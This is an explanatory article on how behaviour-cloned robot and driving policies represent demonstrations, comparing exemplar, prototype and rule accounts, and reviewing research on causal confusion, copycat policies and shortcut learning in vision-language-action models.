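# What policies learned by imitation represent, and how they generalise to new situations

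## Imitation learning and the ways a policy can store what it was shown

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of an agent that already has it. For example, a person guides a robot arm through a task a few hundred times, or a car logs its camera images together with the driver's steering, and a learning algorithm turns the records into a program that acts on its own. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, call the source of the recordings the expert, whether human or program. They reserve the word *demonstration* for records that contain both the states the expert passed through and the action it took in each. The learner uses the demonstrations to acquire a policy, which is a function from what an agent observes to the action it takes, or to a probability for each available action.

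*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) includes ALVINN, a 1988 driving system from Carnegie Mellon University, among the earliest successes in its history of the field. ALVINN's neural network took in a 30-by-32-pixel image, passed it through five hidden units and chose among 30 outputs, and it steered a vehicle autonomously across North America. If every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, the network had about 5,000 weights, roughly as many numbers as five of its input images contain, so it cannot have stored a large collection of road images. A present-day policy may have millions or billions of weights and could store such a collection.

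A trained policy usually matches its teacher in the situations the teacher recorded. Its behaviour in other situations depends on what it stored during training, which could be copies of individual demonstrations, averages of typical cases, a rule over a few features, or variables that track where things are in the world.

### What the training loss settles

The most direct method is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. (Its main alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, first infers the goal behind the behaviour and then looks for actions that serve the goal.) Write the demonstrations as M pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ) of state and action, and the policy's adjustable weights as θ. For a policy that outputs probabilities, training lowers the loss

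L(θ) = −(1/M) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ),

which is small when the policy gives a high probability to what the demonstrator did. For a policy that outputs a single continuous action, a common choice is the mean squared error,

L(θ) = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖π(sᵢ; θ) − aᵢ‖².

Osa and colleagues list several other losses, including the absolute error and the hinge loss. These penalise errors differently, but they all compare the policy with the demonstrator only in the recorded situations. Even there, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis explain, the learner receives the expert's choice as a "hard label". For example, a recording of a driver at a crossroads shows that she turned right, but not how close she came to turning left.

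A small example makes the gap visible. Suppose a robot has to reach for a cup somewhere along a straight line. The demonstrations contain cups at 0, 2 and 10 cm, and each time the hand goes to the cup. The policy π(x) = x has zero loss. So does

π(x) = x + k·x(x − 2)(x − 10)

for every value of k, because the added term vanishes at exactly the three demonstrated positions. For a cup at 5 cm the added term equals −75k. With k = 0 the hand goes to 5 cm, with k = 1/75 it goes to 4, and with k = 0.04 it goes to 2. The loss on these three demonstrations cannot separate the policies, however long training continues.

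Several functions can fit the demonstrations equally well, so which one the network learns also depends on its architecture, its starting weights, the optimiser and any earlier training on other data. These often favour smooth functions, though it is hard to say in advance what "smooth" means for camera images. More demonstrations cover more situations but not all of them, since a kitchen can be arranged in more ways than anyone will record. Researchers call a situation unlike those in the training demonstrations out-of-distribution. A policy in use tends to end up in such situations because each small error takes it a little further from the recorded path.

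Recent robot policies have more elaborate outputs, but the gap remains. Many output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions produced at once, such as the next second of arm movement. A diffusion policy produces its chunk by starting from random noise and removing the noise in several steps. To train one, engineers add a known amount of random noise to a demonstrated chunk and train the network to estimate that noise from the corrupted chunk, the observation and the noise level; the loss is the squared error of the estimate. This helps when demonstrators disagree. If half of them steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a policy trained on squared error over actions learns the mean and drives into the obstacle, whereas a diffusion policy can produce either path, depending on the random start. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes images and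 a written instruction, and is usually built on a vision-language model already trained on large collections of pictures and text. That earlier training may well affect which scenes the policy treats alike, but its robot training still consists of matching recorded actions in recorded states.

### Exemplars, prototypes and rules

Psychologists have long studied a similar problem. Someone who has seen a dozen dogs must decide whether the next animal is a dog, and the earlier examples don't determine the answer. The psychological theories also apply to policies if the label "dog" is replaced with an action. For a policy, a concept is an internal distinction that groups situations and changes the action across the whole group. The theories differ over what such a distinction consists of.

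In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) found that the members of everyday categories are linked by overlapping attributes. An older tradition had assumed that every member of a category has all of its defining features. Rosch and Mervis asked 400 students to list the attributes of everyday things, 20 from each of six categories such as furniture, vehicles and fruit, with a minute and a half for each item. Four of the categories had one attribute common to all 20 members, and two had none. The common attribute for fruit was "you eat it", which is also true of other foods. The items that shared most with the rest of their category were those that other people had rated its best examples. Among furniture, chair ranked highest and telephone lowest. Rosch and Mervis called the clearest cases prototypes, and said explicitly that they were describing how categories are structured, not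 modelling how people learn or process them.

Other psychologists did build processing models on the idea. In these models, a prototype is a summary of many training cases, such as their average. The learner keeps the summary, may forget the cases, and judges a new item by its similarity to each category's summary.

The rival account keeps the cases. An exemplar is a single stored training case, used by comparing new situations with it. In the generalised context model that Robert Nosofsky published in 1986, as *The generalized context model* (2012) sets it out, people represent the category of birds by storing individual birds, and classify a new object by its similarity to what they have stored. The model places every exemplar m at a point in a space whose axes are features such as size or colour, and measures the distance from a new stimulus s as

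d(s, m) = Σⱼ wⱼ |sⱼ − mⱼ|,

where the weight wⱼ expresses how much attention feature j receives. (For features that people cannot attend to separately, such as the hue and saturation of a colour, a straight-line distance fits better.) Similarity falls off exponentially with distance, as exp(−c·d), and the constant c sets how steeply. The probability of putting s in category A is then the summed similarity to the stored members of A, divided by the summed similarity to all stored cases.

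A policy often has to return a quantity where a classifier returns a label. The natural extension is an average of the stored actions aₘ, each weighted by the similarity of its case:

a(s) = Σₘ aₘ exp(−c·d(s, m)) / Σₘ exp(−c·d(s, m)).

The prototype version has the same form, with cluster means in place of cases. If cluster k has mean state pₖ and mean action āₖ, then

a(s) = Σₖ āₖ exp(−c·d(s, pₖ)) / Σₖ exp(−c·d(s, pₖ)).

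A rule is a mapping that depends on a few features and ignores the rest. "Reach to where the cup is" depends only on the cup's position, so it applies in the same way to every cup, including cups unlike any the learner has seen.

Evidence about people supports more than one account. Hampton (2003) reviews these models in *Abstraction and context in concept representation* and reports an experiment in which doctors rated slides of skin diseases and later diagnosed new ones. Although their training had taught them general rules, their diagnoses were biased towards diseases they had recently seen in similar-looking slides. By contrast, he also describes work showing that people's responses tend to look more like comparison with a prototype when a category has many members and is clearly distinct from its neighbours.

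### The three cups worked through

Take the cups at 0, 2 and 10 cm again, and put a new one at 5 cm. Its distances from the stored cases are 5, 3 and 5. With c = 0.5 the corresponding weights are 0.082, 0.223 and 0.082, and the weighted average is

(0 × 0.082 + 2 × 0.223 + 10 × 0.082) / 0.387 = 3.27.

With c = 2, similarity falls much faster with distance, so the exemplar at 2 cm has about 55 times the weight of either of the others. The weighted average is 2.11 cm, close to the 2 cm that the nearest exemplar alone would give. A single prototype has a mean position of 4 cm and a mean action of 4 cm, and because there is no other prototype to match, it returns 4 cm for every cup. The rule gives 5 cm for this cup.

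| Account | Cup at 2 cm (demonstrated) | Cup at 5 cm | Cup at 15 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest exemplar | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Weighted exemplars, c = 0.5 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 9.79 |
| Weighted exemplars, c = 2 | 1.96 | 2.11 | 10.00 |
| One prototype | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rule | 2 | 5 | 15 |

The single prototype misses even the demonstrated cups, with a mean squared error of 18.7, so behaviour cloning would train a policy away from it unless the network were too small to do better. The nearest exemplar and the rule both reach zero loss on the demonstrations, but their outputs differ by 3 cm for the new cup at 5 cm and by 5 cm for the new cup at 15 cm.

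The 15 cm position is the more informative of the two new positions. Between 0 and 10 cm, an exemplar policy can approach the rule by storing more cases. With a demonstration at every half centimetre, nobody could tell the two apart by watching the hand. Storing more cases from that range doesn't help outside it, because a weighted average with positive weights cannot exceed the largest stored action, whatever the value of c, so the hand goes no further than 10 cm.

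DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, applied this test to 108 students, who predicted the length of one bar from the length of another over 200 trials with feedback. The training inputs lay between 30 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the test included lengths below and above that range. In the linear condition the correct response was 2.2 times the input plus 30, so training responses lay between 96 and 184, while an input of 100 called for 250. Someone who returned the response of the most similar stored case would have stayed near 184. The students went well beyond the responses they had learned and roughly followed the shape of the function, with some systematic deviations. They differed a good deal from one another, above all when the function was quadratic. Training on 8, 20 or 50 distinct inputs made no difference, although one might have expected a short list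 to encourage memorising. The same design can be used with a neural network, by training it on part of a range and testing whether its responses go beyond those it was trained on, but the students' results don't show what a network will do.

### Where the accounts run together

The accounts are less distinct than the table makes them look. Exemplars and prototypes are two ends of a scale. With one prototype for all three cups, the policy reaches to 4 cm for the cup at 5 cm. With two, one for the pair at 0 and 2 cm and one for the cup at 10 cm, the nearer prototype is at 1 cm, so the policy reaches there, and the training error falls from 18.7 to 0.67. With three, each prototype is a stored case, and the prototype policy becomes the exemplar policy. The constant c also connects the two. As c shrinks towards zero, all stored cases come to count equally, and the exemplar average moves to 4 cm,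 the same position as the single prototype, although every case is still in memory.

A system can also produce a prototype that it never stored. *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) simulates a memory that stores a separate trace for each experience. A cue activates every trace in proportion to its similarity to the cue, and the memory returns the sum of the activated traces. When cued with a category's name, the model returned the category's prototype, which it assembled during retrieval.

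Nosofsky and Johansen showed that one exemplar model could account for a range of findings that others had explained by rules or prototypes, provided that attention to the features and how steeply similarity falls as cases differ could both change with the task. If all the attention goes to one feature, comparison with stored cases ignores the others, much as a rule would. In *How do we generalize?*, Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021) report that researchers still disagree over whether rule-based generalisation is a special case of such comparison or a separate mechanism. They tried to decide between generalisation from integrated summaries and generalisation computed on the spot from separate memories, and concluded that both probably occur. They also warn against equating a successful generalisation with the mechanism behind it.

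The argument that rules reduce to similarity is more persuasive for labels than for movements. With only two categories, the right answer is always among the stored ones, and shifting attention may be enough to find it. But a cup at 15 cm requires an action that no stored case contains, and no setting of attention or steepness in the averaging formula will produce it.

Whether something counts as an "exemplar" also depends on the level of description. Hampton observes that exemplar models already abstract, since they retain only a stimulus's position in the similarity space. For example, the stored case "cup at 2 cm" reduces a camera image of perhaps a hundred thousand pixels, showing a tablecloth, a shadow and a cup of a certain colour, to one number. It is an exemplar in that it records a single trial, but it also summarises all the images that would have yielded the same number.

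Because the accounts overlap so much, asking which one predicts a policy's behaviour in new cases is more useful than asking which one is true of it. This requires test cases for which the accounts make different predictions. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* reports a brain-imaging experiment in which participants learned two species of cartoon animal that varied in eight two-valued features. Every training animal differed from its species' prototype in exactly two features. The prototype and exemplar models' fits to people's answers tended to rise and fall together, because an animal close to the training animals of a species is usually close to its prototype too. The experiment therefore included animals three features from the prototype, some near a training animal and others far from all of them. If the features receive equal attention, a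 prototype model predicts the same accuracy for both groups, but an exemplar model does not. In the first half of learning, the two models fitted 66 per cent of the 29 participants about equally well; by the final test, the prototype model fitted reliably better for 66 per cent. During learning, activity tracked prototype predictions in some brain regions and exemplar predictions in others, so a learner can apparently use more than one kind of storage at once on the same task.

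### Similarity, storage and readout

Much of the overlap comes from treating several choices as one. Wills, in *Models of Categorization*, divides the formal models into input representations, attention, intermediate representations such as prototypes or exemplars, the gathering of evidence, and the decision. For a policy, three parts are enough: what counts as similar, what is stored, and how the policy uses what is stored to choose an action. Each can change independently, and each affects how the policy behaves in new states.

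Similarity depends on which features the policy uses to describe a scene and how much weight it gives each one. Suppose the cups at 0 and 2 cm were red, the one at 10 cm was blue, and the new cup at 5 cm is blue. If a difference in colour counts as much as 4 cm of distance, the new cup is 9, 7 and 5 units from the stored cases. The nearest is now the one at 10 cm, so the hand goes there instead of to 2 cm, even though the policy has the same memory and consults it in the same way.

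Storage is the part that the words exemplar and prototype describe most directly: three cases, two means or one.

Readout turns whatever is stored into an action, and psychologists' theories of categories included little about it as long as the output was a label. DeLosh and colleagues found that a hybrid model best matched their students' extrapolations. It learned associations between individual inputs and responses, as an exemplar model does, and extended them in a straight line only when it had to respond. Similarly, a policy that stores the three cup cases and draws a line through the two nearest will reach to 15 cm for a cup at 15 cm, even though it stores no rule.

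The coordinates in which a policy records its actions matter just as much. If each demonstration is stored as "move to 0 cm from the cup" rather than as a position on the table, all three stored actions are zero. Their weighted average is then zero for every new cup, so the hand correctly reaches cups at 5 or 15 cm. Any test of the policy's memory would show that it is an exemplar store, but no test of its reaching along this line could distinguish it from the rule. The readout now implements the rule, because it has to find the cup and add its position back in.

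In a neural network, gradient descent on a single loss shapes all these parts together. Roughly, the early layers determine which images produce similar activations (the numbers that the network's internal units take on for a given input), the later layers turn activations into movement, and whatever the network retains of its demonstrations is spread over the weights of both. An observer who sees the hand go to the wrong place therefore cannot tell from that alone which part caused the error, and the remedies differ. Demonstrations with cups of mixed colours would help a policy that compares scenes by colour, but not one that finds the right stored case and then cannot produce a movement outside the recorded range.

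## Which cues a policy uses, and whether by rule or by resemblance

The policy in the last example sent its hand to the wrong place for the blue cup at 5 cm partly because it took colour into account, and partly because it compared whole scenes instead of applying a rule about one feature. Either can happen without the other, since a policy can apply a strict rule to the wrong feature, or compare whole scenes while giving most of the weight to the right one. In ordinary demonstrations the features tend to vary together, so successful runs don't show which of these a policy is doing.

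### Leaving out one combination

*Distinguishing Rule- and Exemplar-Based Generalization in Learning Systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) adapts a test from psychologists' experiments on categories. In its illustration, objects come in two colours and two shapes. Green objects are called "dax" and purple objects "fep", whatever their shape. Colour is the discriminant, the feature that determines the label, and shape is the distractor. No learner sees a green circle during training, and the test asks for the name of one. The experimenter trains the same kind of learner from scratch under three conditions, which differ only in the mix of training examples.

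| Condition | Purple diamonds | Purple circles | Green diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | none | 50% | 50% |
| Zero shot | 50% | none | 50% |
| Partial exposure | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Under cue conflict, colour and shape predict the label equally well in the training examples, but they point to different labels for the green circle. The learner's answer shows which feature it picks up more readily. People usually go by shape and would say "fep".

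In the zero-shot condition, every training object is a diamond, so a circle is a new shape. A rule based on colour labels the green circle "dax". Comparison with stored cases gives the same label, because the green circle shares its colour with the green diamond but has nothing in common with the purple diamond.

Partial exposure adds purple circles, which are labelled "fep". A rule learner gets more evidence that shape doesn't matter, since a fep can now have either shape, and it still calls the green circle "dax". An exemplar learner has no reason to prefer either name, because the green circle matches the green diamond in colour and the purple circle in shape.

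Write A for the accuracy on the withheld combination, with a subscript for the training condition. The two measures are

feature-level bias = A_CC − 0.5

exemplar-versus-rule propensity (EvR) = A_ZS − A_PE.

A positive feature-level bias means that the learner relies more on the discriminant than on the distractor, and a negative one means the reverse. An EvR of zero means that the purple circles made no difference, as expected if the learner follows a rule. The larger the EvR, the more the learner behaves as if it were comparing whole cases.

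### What classifiers do

Dasgupta and colleagues first tested the measures on learners they already understood, using clusters of points in a plane. A linear classifier, which can only draw a straight boundary, had an EvR of zero. The EvR rose when they added the product of the two features as an input, and fell back to zero when they also added a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

Gaussian processes were at the other extreme. They predict by comparing a new point with the training points, and a setting called the lengthscale controls how far apart points can be and still count as similar. Their EvR was high and grew as the lengthscale shrank. A simple example shows why. A Gaussian process has one training point for each feature combination in its training set, labelled +1 for green and −1 for purple. Two points have similarity a if they differ in one feature and a² if they differ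 in both. The output for the green circle is then 0 under cue conflict, a in the zero-shot condition and a² under partial exposure. With a long lengthscale (a = 0.9), the zero-shot and partial-exposure outputs are 0.9 and 0.81, and the learner behaves much like a rule. With a short one (a = 0.1), they are 0.1 and 0.01, so a little noise can change the output's sign under partial exposure.

Neural networks were in between. A network with one hidden layer of 16 units had a higher EvR than one with two units, but arranging the 16 units in four layers of four did not raise it further.

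For text, the researchers trained a small recurrent network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The distractor was whether a review contained the word "film", which is about equally common in both kinds. The table compares the result with those of two idealised learners.

| Learner | Cue conflict | Zero shot | Partial exposure | Feature-level bias | EvR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, no preferred feature | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
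| Exemplar, no preferred feature | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Review classifier | 19.7% | 84% | 30.1% | −0.30 | 0.54 |

The network handled a word well when it had never seen it, but badly when it had seen it only in reviews of one kind. Its EvR is higher than the idealised exemplar learner's, so part of it must come from the network's tendency to rely on a single word, which is an easier cue than sentiment. EvR is therefore not independent of the measure of cue preference.

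The image experiments deal with this better. They use six pairs of attributes from a collection of celebrity photographs, and some of the paired attributes are about equally easy to learn. EvR varied with the feature-level bias, but a fitted line still gave a positive EvR where that bias was zero. The depth and width of the networks made no systematic difference. Blond men are rare in the collection, and a network that had to recognise them as men got 60 per cent right when its training data included blond women, and 75 per cent right when the researchers removed those women.

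Partial exposure also creates a correlation of 0.58 between the two features, which alone might explain the drop in accuracy. To test this, Dasgupta and colleagues built other training mixes with the same correlation, and accuracy on the critical combination was close to the zero-shot level. This control is weaker than it looks, because the new mixes include some examples of the critical combination (an eighth of the training data in one of the photograph experiments), which the other conditions withhold. It still shows that a correlation coefficient is not enough to predict how a learner will extrapolate.

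### The same test on a cloned policy

All of these learners are classifiers, but the design carries over to a policy. Suppose a robot arm has to put red blocks in the left tray and blue blocks in the right one, and a block can start at the front or the back of the table. Colour is the discriminant and position the distractor. The withheld combination is a blue block at the back. With 200 demonstrations per policy, the conditions would be:

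- cue conflict: 100 red blocks at the back, 100 blue at the front;
- zero shot: 100 red and 100 blue, all at the front;
- partial exposure: 50 red at the front, 50 red at the back, 100 blue at the front.

The score is the share of test runs in which the arm carries the blue block to the right tray. If a policy scores 90 per cent after zero-shot training and 55 per cent after partial exposure, its EvR is the difference, 0.35, and training with the red blocks at the back has made it more likely to choose the left tray.

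Control adds difficulties that a classifier doesn't have. Position is irrelevant to the choice of tray, but it affects the grasp, and the zero-shot policy has never reached to the back of the table. If it drops the block there, A_ZS falls and the EvR looks smaller than it is. One fix is to give every policy extra demonstrations of lifting a grey block at both places and setting it down. The back of the table is then no longer entirely new, but the comparison still isolates the effect of having seen red blocks there. A policy trained on squared error may also release the block halfway between the trays, which has no equivalent in a classifier and should be recorded as a separate outcome. And once the arm has started towards the left, its camera images look more like the red demonstrations, so it makes sense to score the first clear movement as well as the final result.

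Repeating the experiment with the roles swapped, so that position decides the tray, would test whether a policy has a stable preference for position. If it does, its feature-level bias should have the opposite sign.

### Examples in training and examples in the prompt

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave the partial-exposure test to transformers, the type of network behind most language models and many VLAs. A transformer can use both information stored in its weights during training and examples in its prompt. Each stimulus consisted of two strings of 32 numbers, one string for each feature. When the transformer was trained on the incomplete set of combinations, it followed the rule completely. When it was given the same kind of set as labelled examples in its prompt, it chose the two competing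 labels equally often, as an exemplar learner would.

A language model with 70 billion parameters, by contrast, generalised partly by rule from its prompt. Chan and colleagues described objects to it by colour and shape words and gave them nonsense names. Because the model already favoured colour, they measured how far its choices moved from a control condition in which neither feature was the better predictor. Models with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters relied less on rules, and the smallest effectively generalised by resemblance to the examples in its prompt. A small transformer also learned to use rules in context when its earlier training required them. This fits the researchers' suggestion that large models learn to do so from the many rule-like regularities in language.

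The result for weights seems to conflict with the earlier one, where networks trained by gradient descent tended towards exemplars. The stimuli may explain some of the difference, since two separate strings of numbers are much easier to tell apart than sentiment and vocabulary in a review, but these two papers don't show how much that matters. The preference can also change during training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares a transformer with ideal strategies for predicting the next step of a random process. Some strategies identify which of the K training processes produced the prompt, and others use only the statistics of the prompt. At intermediate values of K, the network first generalised to new processes, then drifted towards memorising the training set while its training loss kept falling.

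For robots, this means that how a policy generalises from a demonstration could depend on whether the demonstration is in its prompt or its training data. A policy that generalises by resemblance to a demonstration in its prompt may still follow a rule when it is trained on the same demonstration.

### Causal confusion

In imitation learning, the distractor is often a by-product of the expert's own behaviour. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, for example for a pedestrian. A policy that sees both the road and the dashboard can fit the recordings by braking whenever the light is on. When that policy drives, it doesn't brake for pedestrians, because the light comes on only after it brakes. An identical network with the dashboard masked has to attend to pedestrians,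 and drives better despite having less information.

Some parts of a state are causes, which affect the expert's action, and others are nuisance variables, which only accompany it. Causes and nuisance variables are correlated in the recordings because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. When the policy takes over, what happened a moment earlier depends on its own actions rather than the expert's, so the correlation can break.

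To produce the effect on purpose, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations in five control tasks: MountainCar (a car that must climb out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small number on the screen. Policies trained without the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. Yet in Pong, the policy given the number had the lower error on demonstrations not used in training.

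Their remedy has two stages. The first trains a single network to represent 2ⁿ policies, one for each subset of the state's n variables. In each training step a random mask G of zeros and ones hides some variables, and the network receives both the masked state and the mask. The second stage searches for the right mask, which requires some interaction with the environment or an expert. In one version the robot runs the policy under different masks, and a linear regression on the total reward of each episode shows which variables help. In the other, an expert labels the states on which the masked policies disagree most.

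Running the policies worked well on MountainCar and Hopper, where tens of episodes were enough to find the true causes. In Pong, a separate network first compressed the screen into 30 variables. The variables that the search discarded encoded the printed digit, and those it kept encoded the ball and paddles. The method depends on causes and nuisances being in separate variables like this. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three variables together, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Expert queries were also ineffective on the Atari games. All the tests used nuisance variables that the researchers had added.

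Later methods try to get the missing information with less effort. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state of an episode and uses the results to mask confusing inputs, without asking the expert anything. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where a human looks while acting, and improves an older method, OREO, which hides whole objects at random during training. All of these methods use something besides pairs of states and actions, because the pairs alone fit both the right cue and the wrong one.

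### Copying the previous action

A policy can infer the driver's last action from recent camera frames, even when that action isn't printed on the screen. Engineers often give a policy several frames because a single one doesn't show how fast other cars are moving. The frames also reveal what the driver was just doing, which is usually what the driver does next. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. If the driver moves off once in a 300-frame recording, a policy that always repeats the previous action is right in all but one frame (99.7 per cent), but on the road it would never move off.

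Wen and colleagues looked for such copying in six simulated robots, hiding their velocities so that a policy needed two frames to estimate them. They trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. If a policy copies its earlier actions, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were for all six robots. For the Hopper robot, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the imitating policy. Across the robots, policies that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to get a smaller share of the expert's reward. A two-legged walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some policies for a running robot never started to move.

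Policies given two frames did better than policies given one on five of the six robots, so Wen and colleagues kept both frames and changed what the network could retain from them. An encoder turns the frames into a list of activations, from which a decoder computes the action. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from the activations, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction difficult. Since the previous and next actions have much in common, removing all information about the previous action would make the next one harder to predict. The adversary therefore also receives the next action as an input, so that the encoder is rewarded only for removing information that the two actions do not share. A further penalty discourages the encoder from passing on unnecessary information.

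The full method raised mean reward from 592 to 1,296 for the walker and from 293 to 1,086 for Hopper, whose expert scored 1,780. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet for policies that work from images.

### Why held-out demonstrations miss a wrong cue

Engineers normally check a learner on data that they kept back from training. For a policy these data are more demonstrations, and the check estimates

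E over s ~ d_expert of ℓ(π(s), a*(s)),

the average error ℓ between the policy's action π(s) and the expert's action a*(s), over the states that the expert visits. What matters in use is the error over the states that the policy visits, d_policy. If the light and the brake agree throughout d_expert, then no sample from it can distinguish a policy that watches the light from one that watches the road, however large the sample is. Overfitting has nothing to do with it. The policy has learned a regularity that really does hold in new recordings of the expert.

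A policy with lower error can even behave worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained driving policies in the game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past positions. Wen and colleagues report a similar result for Hopper when they use their adversary without the additional penalty.

| Policy | Error on held-out demonstrations | Behaviour when running |
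|---|---|---|
| Driving, with history | 0.834 (perplexity) | distance 145, 6.5 collisions |
| Driving, without history | 0.989 (perplexity) | distance 269, 3.4 collisions |
| Hopper, plain cloning | 0.00089 (squared error) | reward 293 |
| Hopper, with adversary | 0.00948 (squared error) | reward 683 |

The Hopper policy with the adversary had more than ten times the error in predicting the expert but earned over twice the reward. An engineer who picked policies by held-out error would have chosen the wrong one both times. Held-out error is still useful for ruling out policies that have learned very little, but it ranks policies badly when an easy cue is available. Only a test in which the cue no longer coincides with the right action can then show which policy is better.

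### Shortcuts from the way datasets are assembled

Large robot datasets can create such cues without any feedback from the policy's own actions, because they pool recordings from laboratories that each use their own tasks and cameras. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million episodes. Images within each of its sub-datasets vary much less than those in ordinary vision datasets, and the sub-datasets hardly overlap. A policy can therefore use the camera view to identify the laboratory and the likely task. When the researchers asked three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three consistently went to pick up a coke can. The spoon task occurs in one sub-dataset and the coke can in another.

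Xing and colleagues measure the strength of such a link by the mutual information I between a task factor u, such as the instruction, and an irrelevant factor v, such as the viewpoint. They normalise it by the entropies H, which express how varied each factor is:

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

Take two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, and assume that tasks and viewpoints are independent inside each. The only link is then one bit, which of the two sub-datasets an episode belongs to, and the formula becomes

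Ī = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum, in bits, of the four entropies inside the sub-datasets. If each has one task and one viewpoint, C = 0 and Ī = 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, C = 8 and Ī = 1/3.

In the second case, the viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset perfectly, but it is no longer enough to determine the task. Each sub-dataset contains four tasks, so the policy has to use the instruction to choose among them. With only one task per viewpoint, it could ignore the instruction and still match every demonstration. Overlap between the sub-datasets has a larger effect, since a second formula gives an upper limit of zero on Ī when they share all their tasks and viewpoints.

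To test this, the researchers used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for a robot arm. They paired one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions in one training sub-dataset, and a second range with another set in a second sub-dataset. At test time they swapped the pairings, which put the two cues in conflict. They tried a diffusion policy without language input, a small VLA, and π0, a large VLA with extensive earlier training on robot data. All three went from complete failure to some success when the sub-datasets were more varied internally and differed less from each other. More object positions did not reduce the shortcut in the diffusion policy, perhaps because it received no instruction to indicate which feature mattered. Raising the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 hurt the small VLA when every task had its own viewpoint, reducing its success under swapped pairings to zero.

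Xing and colleagues got the clearest numbers, using a real arm with two cameras. They fine-tuned π0 on one object seen from viewpoint A and another seen from viewpoint B, each with its own instruction, then swapped the viewpoints. "Shortcut degree" is a human rating of how far the policy performs the task that the viewpoint suggests.

| Training data for π0 | Shortcut degree | Success with swapped viewpoints |
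|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Plus a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus synthetic images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The demonstrations with the third object never show the first two objects from their missing viewpoints, so a policy that stored exemplars and compared new cases to them with fixed attention weights would gain no closer match for the test cases. The large improvement therefore suggests that the new data changed which features the policy treated as relevant. The experiment was small, though, and the researchers did not identify which cues policies pick up from the full collection.

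Later tests have found the same kind of failure in newer policies. In a similar LIBERO diagnostic, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports that a variant that did not separate task from viewpoint never completed the commanded task when the view was swapped. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that some policies keep high success on LIBERO even with the instruction removed. Language can also be the shortcut. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recombined instructions about place (top or bottom) with instructions about colour (red or blue). The policy GR00T-N1.6 moved towards the correct target in 100 per cent of the place trials but only 5 per cent of the colour trials, where chance is 50 per cent. A score so far below chance means that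 the policy was following something consistently. The proposed explanation is that the word "red" triggered a downward movement wherever the red object was, which would mean that the policy had learned a consistent rule based on the wrong feature.

### Spurious by whose standard?

In the cue-conflict condition, "spurious" describes what the designer wants, not anything about the policy. Colour and shape fit the training data equally well, and if the experimenter relabels shape as the discriminant, the feature-level bias changes sign although the learner is the same. *CIVIL* (2025) gives a similar household example, in which a cup always stands next to a bowl and the robot learns to find the cup by looking at the bowl. Nothing in the recordings shows that the cup was the target.

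Under partial exposure, the training data narrow down the possible rules more. They rule out shape alone, because a learner that called every diamond "dax" would misname the purple diamonds, which are a quarter of its training examples. But "dax means green and diamond-shaped" fits every example, and only a preference for simple rules counts against it. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that in some domains circles follow different rules from diamonds, and that comparing new cases with similar ones then works better.

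The brake light is different, because de Haan and colleagues have a standard that doesn't depend on what the designer wanted the policy to learn. If someone switches the light on by hand, the driver won't brake, so the light is not a cause of her braking. By the same test, the camera's position in the real-arm experiment is not a cause of the operator's choice of task, because an operator given the same instruction still does the same task after the camera is moved.

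This standard identifies the causes of the demonstrator's actions, which may not be the ones the designer hoped for. Suppose a demonstrator always picks up the red cup first because she likes red, but the designer wanted the nearest cup picked up first. A policy that picks red cups has imitated her correctly, because colour caused her choices. Whether its behaviour is an error depends on what the designer intended, but we can predict the behaviour without knowing that. If the nearest cup is blue and a red one is further away, a policy that goes by colour will reach for the red one.

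## Policies that recall individual demonstrations

When a policy chooses between two trays or two cups, we can't tell from the choice whether it is replaying a demonstration, because each option occurs in some demonstration. Arm movements are better evidence because they contain more detail. A chunk of 16 commands with seven numbers each contains 112 numbers, and if these nearly match one recorded chunk although the scene is new, replay is a plausible explanation. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such matches for a robot that grasps cups, and argues that a diffusion policy trained on a small dataset works as a lookup table, finding the training image most like the current one and repeating the actions recorded with it.

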